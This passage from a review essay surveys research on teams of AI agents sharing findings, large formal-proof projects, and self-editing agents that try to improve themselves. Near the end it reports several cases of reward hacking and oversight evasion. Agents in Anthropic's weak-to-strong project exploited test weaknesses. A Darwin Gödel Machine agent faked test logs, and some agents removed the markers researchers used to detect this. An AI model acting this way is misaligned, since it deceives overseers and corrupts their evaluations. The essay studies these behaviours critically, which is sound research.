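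Using the same number of tokens, sharing groups scored 0.14 percentage points higher than isolated ones with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points higher with GLM-5.3-Flash. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Sharing did change how the groups learned. GLM's sharing groups averaged 1.3 points higher over the whole run, but the isolated agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's sharing groups reached about the same accuracy as isolated ones with a third fewer learning tokens, partly because copying a tested skill avoids the 100-example test that every new revision needs.

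The agents did build on one another's work. By the end, 83% of the skills in use in the GPT-OSS groups and 57% of those in the GLM groups had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. But the five skills in a GPT-OSS sharing group typically all descended from one early revision, while five isolated agents kept nearly five separate lines of revisions. Sharing GLM groups kept 2.3 lines on average, compared with five for isolated agents. A long chain of improvements can therefore look like compounding even when the group would have done as well without it.

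When every GLM agent had to copy exactly four times, spreading the copies over the run gave a final score 2.4 points higher than making them all in the first ten rounds, and 3.0 points higher than isolated learning. The comparison with isolated learning matched rounds but not tokens. Spreading out the copies gave agents time to improve their files before others copied them. About a fifth of the files copied in the first ten rounds were still the starting file that every agent already had.

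The language models may be bad at deciding when to copy. Jha and colleagues replaced their judgement with a rule that chose at random between revising an agent's own skill and copying a particular peer. A standard search program, OpenEvolve, handled the revisions and picked which skill to use. Compared with isolated agents running the same program, agents following the random rule used about three-quarters fewer learning tokens and finished with nearly the same accuracy. With the same number of tokens, they were 1.6 points ahead with GLM and 0.6 with GPT-OSS. Only the GLM lead was statistically significant, and that test did not correct for multiple comparisons. This weakly supports premise 2, but the result is better than when the agents chose for themselves.

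Another experiment in the paper shows how easily a test's design can favour sharing. Agents scheduled jobs using one of eight fixed written procedures. At first, isolated agents had to keep the procedure they started with, while sharing agents could get better ones from their peers, so sharing appeared to help. Most of the advantage disappeared once every agent could acquire any of the eight procedures by itself.

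The IFBench result is limited because all five agents practised on the same 100 examples. An agent that copied a peer's skill benefited from the peer's search but gained no new data. In a real team, agents with different jobs would have more to teach one another. The models were also fairly cheap, and stronger models might make better use of their peers.

### Adding a leader and assigned roles

The agents in those experiments each pursued their own reward, and nobody organised them. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which every agent works on the same complete task, while a leader agent reads their reports, gives advice and decides which findings to pass on. Each member has its own harness, which includes a research direction, background knowledge and a set of skills. The leader assigns roles by choosing harnesses that suit the task.

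A shared record in this system has five parts: the observed result, the proposed explanation, the conditions the agent tested, the remaining uncertainty, and references to the supporting files. For example, an agent might find that a change makes a program faster but causes wrong answers on some inputs, perhaps because it skips a processing step. If the agent recorded only that the change fails, other agents would be steered away from a useful idea. The full record lets another agent restore the missing step and check whether the program is still faster.

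Every record is also labeled "problem" or "positive". The leader may send an unresolved problem to only one agent besides the one that found it, so that a puzzling failure doesn't draw the whole team into the same investigation. The leader can relabel the record as positive only by adding new supporting evidence, and can then send the finding to any agent that might use it. The system checks that the evidence exists but not that it proves the solution works. Agents can still look up public records themselves, so the limit applies only to what the leader sends them.

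Zhou and colleagues tested three arrangements of four agents on GPU kernels, the small programs that do the calculations inside a graphics chip. The agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared findings and had assigned roles. The table gives the final kernel's running time in milliseconds, so lower is better. The task codes come from KernelBench, a standard set of GPU kernel problems.

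| Model and task | Independent | Sharing | Sharing and roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, L1P63 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6-Astra, L2P71 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6-Astra, L3P10 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6-Astra, L3P19 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, L1P63 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, L2P71 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, L3P10 | failed | failed | failed |
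| GPT-5.6-Luna, L3P19 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

Combining sharing with roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven cases where the agents succeeded, with running times 1.9% to 27.5% below those of independent agents. Sharing without roles helped Astra on all four tasks but Luna on only one of three, and it made Luna's kernel 31% slower on L1P63.

These numbers come from single runs, so each gap is weak evidence on its own, and the 1.3% gap between sharing with and without roles on Astra's L3P19 is almost no evidence at all. It is more persuasive that sharing with roles won all seven comparisons. If the three arrangements were equally good and the results independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 2,200. The results aren't really independent, because both models worked on the same tasks, but luck alone is still an unlikely explanation.

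A bigger problem is that no team had roles without sharing. Four agents with different research directions might beat four similar ones even if they never communicated, so the experiment doesn't show whether sharing adds anything once the roles are in place. Zhou and colleagues also didn't match the total computing across the arrangements, and the leader used extra tokens to read and give advice. In their main comparison, each researcher on the team had its own hour, while Codex-Goal, an OpenAI coding agent that works towards a set goal, had one hour in total. With more total time, the team produced kernels with a 32% to 37% higher average speedup than Codex-Goal's.

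The "RSI" in the system's name stands for recursive self-improvement, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether later campaigns (each one run on one task) went better because of earlier ones. After each campaign, the leader reviews the records and revises the harnesses for later teams, but its own policy never changes. The revisions go into use if their format and references are correct, without a test of whether they help.

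### When sharing makes agents alike

Roles may help because they keep the agents different. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied how reading one another's work affects those differences. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation problems that a program could score, such as packing circles into a square, and gave every method the same budget. No model was best on every problem. For example, Claude did best at packing circles, and Gemini did best on a problem about sets of whole numbers.

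In three of the methods, agents revised, criticised or debated one another's full solutions. Compared with independent work, this raised scores by 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 when all the agents ran the same model, but lowered them by 0.02 to 0.08 when the agents ran different models. In a fourth method, agents wrote proposals without seeing one another's, and another agent then combined them. Scores rose slightly for both kinds of team. None of the ten methods tested, with or without interaction, beat the best single-agent approach on average.

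Ann and colleagues call the loss an "interaction tax" and argue that reading complete solutions pulls agents towards the same answer. Their figures only partly support this. The average distance between solutions was 0.312 after debate, almost the same as the 0.315 for independent proposals. It fell much further, to 0.229, when an agent combined independent proposals, usually by copying the best one. The advantage of mixing models also depended heavily on one problem, where GPT-4o always gave the same simple answer, which happened to score well. Without that problem, the measured benefit of a mixed team fell from 0.188 to 0.014.

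The result on criticism is easier to interpret. In one task, the agents had to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit. A critic can easily see that a bag is too heavy and suggest removing something. Mixed teams that debated produced a valid answer in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for same-model teams. In another task, they had to find a large set of numbers between 1 and 100 with no three evenly spaced. Three numbers that break this rule are hard to spot, and mixed teams succeeded in 0 of 10 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for same-model teams. With only ten runs of each, the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

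Ten agents that all run the same model may therefore gain a little from reading one another's work, because they have fewer differences to lose. Ann and colleagues suggest that agents could exchange scores, descriptions of methods and causes of failure instead of finished solutions, though they did not test this. The five-part record in AReaL-RSI is close to what they describe. *CoMem* (2026) takes a related approach, in which each agent keeps a private memory and only selected lessons enter a common pool. It did better than other teams with memory on household and planning tasks. This is evidence about how agents should share, but it does not show whether sharing is better than working apart.

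### Tasks that split and tasks that build

Much of the disagreement about agent teams comes from testing them on different tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, with the same tools, prompts and limit on total reasoning steps. Teams scored 0.3% lower than a single agent on average, but individual results ranged from 81% higher to 70% lower.

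The largest gain came on financial analysis. A team with a coordinator could assign company filings, news and operations to different agents and combine their findings, which raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63. The worst losses were on Minecraft crafting tasks, where each step depends on the one before. Every kind of team scored at least 39% lower than a single agent on these tasks. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the blocks and craft it. A team would use some of its steps to have one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left fewer steps for crafting.

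Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, a single agent solved 52% on average, and all four kinds of team did worse. But on office tasks, where a single agent scored 63%, one kind of team still improved on that by about 6%. If the pattern holds, today's teams will become less useful for today's tasks as models improve, and people will need harder tasks to benefit from teamwork.

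This study compares a team with one agent that has the whole budget, which is a somewhat different question from premise 2. It also included a team of independent agents, which did very badly on some tasks. But that team joined its members' answers together without picking the best one, so we can infer little from its failures about agents that work apart and submit their best result.

Even a useful team can be too large. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents that build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as teams grew further. Low use per agent doesn't show that a team is efficient, since eight agents that each use few tokens can still use far more in total than one agent.

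The best evidence for premise 2 comes from tasks where discoveries build on one another. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games whose rules players must work out as they go. Each game has six to ten levels. Newer models solve these games easily, so the researchers used an older one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that usually failed. A team of five communicating agents completed 8.0% of games. When five agents played in isolation, at least one succeeded on 2.2%.

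Communication roughly doubled the tokens each team used, but the extra tokens don't explain the gain. It took 33 isolated agents, using 4.9 times as many tokens, to match the team of five. Isolated agents did lead up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, since the teams spent part of their early effort on coordination. On one game, isolated agents failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five finished it 65% of the time. Teams never completed 21 of the 25 games, but on average they got further than isolated agents in 18 of the 25.

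Sharing also helped in work that looks more like research. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping its accuracy at 99.4% or better. The best team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best isolated agent and 2,461 for the best known human solution. On command-line tasks, however, teams of two did no better than two independent agents. Park and colleagues suggest that agents on those tasks couldn't reliably tell which unfinished solution was better and worth adopting.

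### Whether the results conflict

The results are mostly consistent once differences between the tasks are taken into account. Agents choosing among slot-machine arms can copy a peer's choice, but they can't improve the arm itself. In a game, an agent that learns from a peer how to clear level three can spend its own effort on level four. Sharing seems to help when discoveries build on one another, agents can use a trustworthy score to tell which ones are good, and the budget is large enough to make up for the resources used in communicating. Tuning a training program meets these conditions fairly well, since accepted changes often add up and the error on unseen text is easy to measure. A trustworthy score is very important because agents can share a trick for cheating a test as easily as a real discovery.

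Sharing can help even when no one imposes roles. The successful teams in Park and colleagues' experiments had no roles and no leader. Forced exploration is not enough by itself, as the bandit game showed. But the clearest successes had rules that kept the agents from all doing the same thing. Each of Park and colleagues' agents had to declare an approach that no other agent had taken. It could adopt a peer's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then had to keep one variation of its own. The group-evolving agents described earlier, which beat an isolated system at about the same cost, also followed a human-written formula for choosing parents.

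Stronger models may need fewer of these rules. Sharing without roles helped GPT-6-Astra on every kernel task but often hurt the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna, and the models that did poorly in the bandit game were much smaller than either. Single runs on four tasks can't establish this. If it is true, it would explain some of the disagreement between the studies, and negative results from small models would not hold as models improve.

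Premise 2 is therefore true for some tasks and some ways of organising a team, but not for all agents that share. People wrote the rules that made sharing work, which is a problem for a group that is supposed to improve itself. When Jha and colleagues let the agents decide when to copy, that decision was the part the agents did worst, and premise 3 requires a group that can get better at that kind of decision.

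## What large teams of agents have achieved and who organised them

Mathematics suits teams of agents unusually well, because each theorem can help prove the next and a computer can check every proof. Of four large projects from 2026, three were in mathematics. Anthropic produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the solution to a famous open question about fluids. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the fourth project, which was AI safety research at Anthropic in April.

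| Project | Shared store | Who divided the work | Check | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | Graph of statements and proofs | Agents, with priorities from a researcher | Proof checker | Dozens of agents, 11 days, 6 billion output tokens |
| Finite simple groups | Blueprint and proof code | Axiom's staff | Proof checker | Dozens of agents, 24 days |
| Navier–Stokes | Messages within groups | OpenAI's researchers, between groups | Proof checker, at the end | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens |
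| AI safety research | Forum and code store | Researchers, who assigned directions | Score from a remote server | Nine agents, 5 days, $18,000 |

### A graph of what to prove next

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to rewrite a simplified version of that proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lean requires the steps that human proofs leave readers to fill in, and the result ran to 13 million lines.

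The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they duplicated work. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that members of the lab had built for such projects. It keeps theorem statements in a graph that links each statement to the smaller ones it depends on. Any agent can split a statement into parts, look up which unproved parts are ready and try to prove one. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for results they might reuse.

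Within this structure, the agents made most of the decisions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents also corrected one another's planning. One had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, and another noticed that the lemma's proof relied on a result the project had expected to take months.

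The team also seemed to speed up. It had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end, so roughly two-thirds came in the last five days. But theorems differ greatly in difficulty, and agents can raise the count by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Later theorems could also draw on thousands of earlier ones, which could produce this speed-up even if the team never changed how it worked.

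In a later experiment, Anthropic gave the agents more control. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. The lead split up the problem, and the helpers used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. This team used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

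This is the best evidence from these projects that agents can organise a large job for themselves. But they had a newer model and a head start of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, so the result doesn't show that their organisation was better than Prove2Me's. They saved mainly tokens and calendar time. If all 1,000 agents ran throughout, they used 28,700 agent-hours, as many as 109 agents would use in 11 days. That is probably more than the first team used with its dozens of agents.

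People still imposed the hierarchy, perhaps because agents work poorly without one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents currently struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. People also rebuilt the infrastructure, giving each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine. In earlier trials, 100 agents had shared a single machine, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

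### Why agents can build on a checked theorem

If one agent proves a fact about a family of curves, a second agent can use it without reading the proof or knowing whether the first agent is reliable, because Lean has already checked every step. This checking matters more as the project grows. The first Fermat proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had one chance in a thousand of containing an undetected error, the chance that all were correct would be less than one in a trillion.

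Proofs checked in Lean also stay valid when the agents who wrote them were badly organised, so a later team can reuse them. About 7% of the final Fermat proof, excluding boilerplate code, came from the failed attempts, in which using Lean had not been enough to keep the agents working together.

Human mathematicians have no such protection. About 100 of them wrote the original classification of finite simple groups, which runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. While translating it into 43.1 million lines of Lean, Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many small errors. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the new proof takes a different route around it.

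The agents on that project had much more human direction than the Fermat teams did. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors and includes the blueprint that Axiom gave the agents at the start. The project shows that dozens of agents can complete an enormous job from a good plan, but it is weak evidence that they could have written the plan themselves.

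A proof checker such as Lean rejects bad proofs, but it can't identify a false statement before an agent has wasted a day trying to prove it. In the first Fermat run, Lean guaranteed correctness, and other agents saved effort by usually checking whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. They caught several false statements early.

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and that the statement may not mean what its author thinks. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic checked for this by confirming that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. After that check, an oddly worded definition within the proof could not make the theorem false, but it could still mislead a later team that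 reused it.

A finished proof becomes a lasting shared memory when it can be reused. Axiom has also formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, people and agents can import its definitions and theorems directly into new proofs. Such a library has to meet a higher standard than a single result. Most of the first Fermat proof, for instance, does not yet meet the standard for inclusion in Mathlib. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but expect a badly run one to do lasting damage.

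### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

The Fermat and finite simple groups teams had a published proof to follow, but OpenAI's agents had to find their own proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force acting on it.

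OpenAI's researchers steered this search heavily. On 1 September they started groups of agents on several famous problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. Meanwhile, a group of nearly 100 agents worked on an easier version of the question, for a fluid with no viscosity and no external force, and unexpectedly solved it after about 50 hours.

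The researchers then moved agents from the other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution. They encouraged groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group for new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. The researchers also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through.

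The organisation changed during the run in ways that probably helped, but people decided on the changes. Agents did some of the coordination, since Codex combined the findings. The groups worked separately for a while and then pooled their results, which resembles the better schedule in Jha and colleagues' copying experiment, where agents improved their skills before others copied them. This schedule plausibly contributed to the run's success, but OpenAI did not test it against others.

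Agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 output tokens. They had no complete proof to check during most of the work. GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified the Lean version afterwards, which took 17 hours. Lean established that the final proof was correct, but the agents and researchers had to judge which unfinished ideas were worth pursuing. The project shows that a large team can make progress without a proof checker checking every contribution, at least if its members are very good at mathematics.

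Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost of the work in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million and the 6 billion spent on the first Fermat proof $300,000. These figures are rough because both projects used internal models and the calculation leaves out input tokens.

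### When the only check is a score

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, but software comes fairly close because tests catch many mistakes. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes using 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work cost $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three kinds of processor. Building the kernel is a demanding test, but a compiler can pass it and still mishandle some other program.

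Experiments are harder to check because their results are noisy. Suppose each of the roughly 680 failed changes in Karpathy's autoresearch project had a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. A team that saved every apparent success would add about 34 useless changes to its shared memory along with the 20 real ones. If the team repeated each apparent success once, fewer than two useless changes would survive on average, but it would have to run about 54 more experiments. Repeating an experiment may cost too much when it is a training run that takes weeks.

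Anthropic's April project had an unusually good score, and even that was much weaker than a proof. Its nine agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, were looking for ways to train a strong model using only the labels, some of them wrong, that a weaker model provides. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. The score was the performance gap recovered:

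PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If teacher is 60%, student is 75% and ceiling is 80%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work. They shared findings on a forum and uploaded copies of their code, which other agents could download. The agents made rapid progress, but the human result isn't a fair measure of what people could do with the same budget, because the researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from.

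The agents also exploited weaknesses in the tests. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer to each question was often correct, which let them score well without solving the research problem. On coding questions, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually right. The main test, predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, was harder to cheat because the correct labels stayed on a remote server. But agents could submit as many answers as they liked and see each score. The choice of methods therefore depended partly on those scores, so the 0.97 is not strictly a held-out result.

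Tests on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 in the main test and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of getting the larger model's judgements was too crude, so the method may still work. But other agents could not have safely built on it as they could on a theorem, because a training method that works in one project may fail in the next.

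### What a comparison group would add

The results of these projects are not in doubt, but it is unclear what produced them. Ten thousand agents that never communicated might also have solved Navier–Stokes, as might a single group of 100 using the newer model. Finding out would require running those alternatives at matched cost, which nobody wants to do when a single attempt costs millions of dollars. Once a team has published a proof, a fair second attempt also requires a model that has not been exposed to the proof.

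Park and colleagues compared communicating agents with isolated ones on a smaller problem, packing irregular tiles into as little space as possible. A team of four agents that communicated scored 0.922, beating the previous record of 0.894. The best of four isolated agents scored 0.893, so communication accounted for a gain of about 0.03.

The April project did include a comparison, but it tested how to organise a sharing team, not whether sharing helps. Each agent in one team of nine received a different research direction, and the agents in another team of nine did not. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. Agents in the other team soon crowded into a few approaches, such as having the strong model train on its own answers. People had to provide the variety, but more human direction was not always better, since human-written step-by-step workflows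 often made the agents perform worse in preliminary experiments.

Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared an older and a newer agent swarm from the coding company Cursor by having each build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The newer swarm coordinated better and produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor sells coding agents and ran the test itself, but the result suggests that better organisation can save a lot of money even when it doesn't produce a better program. Premise 3 requires the agents themselves to find such improvements, and then to get better at finding them.

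## Whether an improved system is better at making improvements

Programs that rewrite their own code test premise 3 most directly, because researchers can replace the part that does the rewriting and see whether the next changes are better. Most of these programs are single agents that produce successive versions of themselves, so they test whether one agent can get better at making improvements more than whether a team can.

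### An archive of self-edited agents

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature for itself and edits its own code to add it. If the edited copy can still edit code, the system adds it to an archive of all the earlier agents. Any agent in the archive can make the next edit, but those with high scores and few descendants are more likely to.

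The first agent fixed 20% of a sample of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the best agent after 80 rounds fixed 50%. Both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gain came entirely from the harness. The agents had built an editing tool that replaces a single passage instead of a whole file. They had also begun to attempt each task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. The changes also helped when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

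A fixed improver could have produced a rise like this. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the first agent did all the editing. Its edited copies still entered the archive and could serve as the starting point for more edits, but they never edited anything themselves. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) lists the scores of the full system and three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
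|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy choice of which agent to edit | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

On SWE-bench, the full system improved by 30 points. The fixed editor achieved 19 of those points, and letting the improved agents do the editing added the other 11. The fixed editor's gains also tapered off quickly, while the full system continued to improve. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements. But results could vary a lot between runs, because one good edit can start a whole family of strong agents. Checking this would be slow, since a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

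The archive mattered even more than self-editing. Without it, the system gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. A greedy rule that favours the highest scorer reduced the gains about as much as freezing the editor did. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

Self-editing agents can also damage their ability to judge changes. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log of tests it had never run, then later read the log and concluded that its changes had passed. When the researchers asked the system to reduce this behaviour, some agents removed the markers the researchers used to detect it. An agent that accepts its own fake results will keep useless changes, so this kind of reward hacking can make it worse at making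 improvements even while its score rises.

### High scorers with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at editing itself, since editing itself is also a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the score that a search method used when choosing which agent to edit with the best score that any of that agent's descendants reached.

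An agent's own score was only weakly related to how well its descendants performed. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA, another self-editing coding agent (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.383 and 0.274, respectively. A mediocre agent's descendants can keep improving while a high-scoring agent's descendants do poorly.

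Wang and colleagues therefore choose agents by the record of the whole family, which they call a clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. They estimate an agent's promise as

clade score = tests passed by the clade / all tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three children pass 24, 25 and 26. Agent B passes 24, but its children pass 30, 31 and 33. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B for the next edit, because B's clade (B and its children) passed 118 of 240 tests, or 49%, while A's passed 105, or 44%.

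The clade score predicted the success of descendants better, with correlations of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant to keep the comparison fair, and gave more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade score's lead on SWE-bench was much smaller, at 0.512 compared with 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA.

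With 800 test runs each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much computing time, 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231, partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel.

Descendants inherit their founder's tools as well as its way of editing, so a successful clade doesn't prove that its founder was a good editor. The weak correlations still show that task scores are a poor guide to which agent will lead to further improvement. A team of ten agents that tunes training programs could therefore be wrong to let its best tuner rewrite the team's rules.

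### Hyperagents and improvement@k

The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a step that its agents cannot edit. People wrote this step specifically for coding, and it turns the logs of failed attempts into an instruction about what to change next. The same lead researcher's next system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removed this restriction on editing. It put a task agent, which does the work, in the same editable program as a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The change matters most outside coding, because getting better at reviewing papers, for example, does not make an agent better at rewriting software.

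Over 100 rounds, the hyperagents worked on predicting which papers AI conferences had accepted and on writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. On held-out tests, the best agents' median scores over five runs were 0.710 for paper predictions and 0.372 for reward functions. When the original meta agent did all the editing, the medians were 0.0 and 0.213.

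The meta agents also built themselves a memory. One wrote a tracker that recorded each version's score and calculated whether recent versions were doing better than older ones. Another saved notes on what it had learned. It wrote that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. It later noted that version 66 had overcorrected and was accepting 94% of papers. The agent was thus recording how its own attempts at improvement had gone, as well as how to do the task.

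To measure the improver separately from the thing it improves, Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k, or imp@k:

imp@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

A meta agent can produce up to k new task agents, starting from a given one and building on its descendants. Separate validation tasks determine which of them counts as the best. The meta agent cannot change during the measurement, so a high result means it was already good at improving other agents.

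Zhang and colleagues then moved hyperagents from the paper and robot runs to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. By transferring the two parts separately, they could see which one carried the benefit:

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Original | From earlier runs | 0.100 |
| From earlier runs | Original | 0.620 |
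| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which had learned something about improving agents that was useful in a field it had never worked in. Agents transferred from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the paper and robot tasks had an imp@50 of 0.0, so good results on those tasks were not enough to produce this benefit.

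This result is limited because the baseline was easy to beat. The original task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and in a typical run the original meta agent failed to fix that in 50 attempts. Some of the 0.620 therefore reflects the ability to fix a simple formatting problem. It is unclear how much the new meta agent would improve a task agent that already worked.

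A longer experiment was less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues had the transferred and original hyperagents work on the grading task for 200 rounds, this time letting the meta agents rewrite themselves. The transferred hyperagents improved faster early on, but the original ones nearly caught up. The median was 0.640 for the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 for the original ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience therefore sped up progress but did not clearly raise the level the system could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

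### Seven rewrites in eight days

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied self-editing to work much closer to AI research. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and tries to improve the program's score, for example by making a machine learning model more accurate. The agent can see a public score while it works and submits one solution after spending a fixed dollar budget on tokens and computing. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code of earlier research agents and the grades they received, then rewrites the best one so far.

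The grade is the average result of the submitted solutions on private data that the research agent never sees, so an agent that only learns to exploit the public score should get a poor grade. Because the budget is fixed, an agent also can't improve its grade by using more resources, so a gain has to come from a better way of working.

The outer agent was a commercial research agent that Weco AI, the company behind the project, had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 that Weco's own agent scored in the inner loop. In two further runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

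Some of the most important changes were to the agent's search. The first research agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent has five drafting strategies, including a cautious one and one that rewrites aggressively. It usually chooses the strategy that looks most promising, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. Every fifth step, it continues the best solution so far under a different strategy, which gives it a way to make progress when scores stop improving without discarding a good solution.

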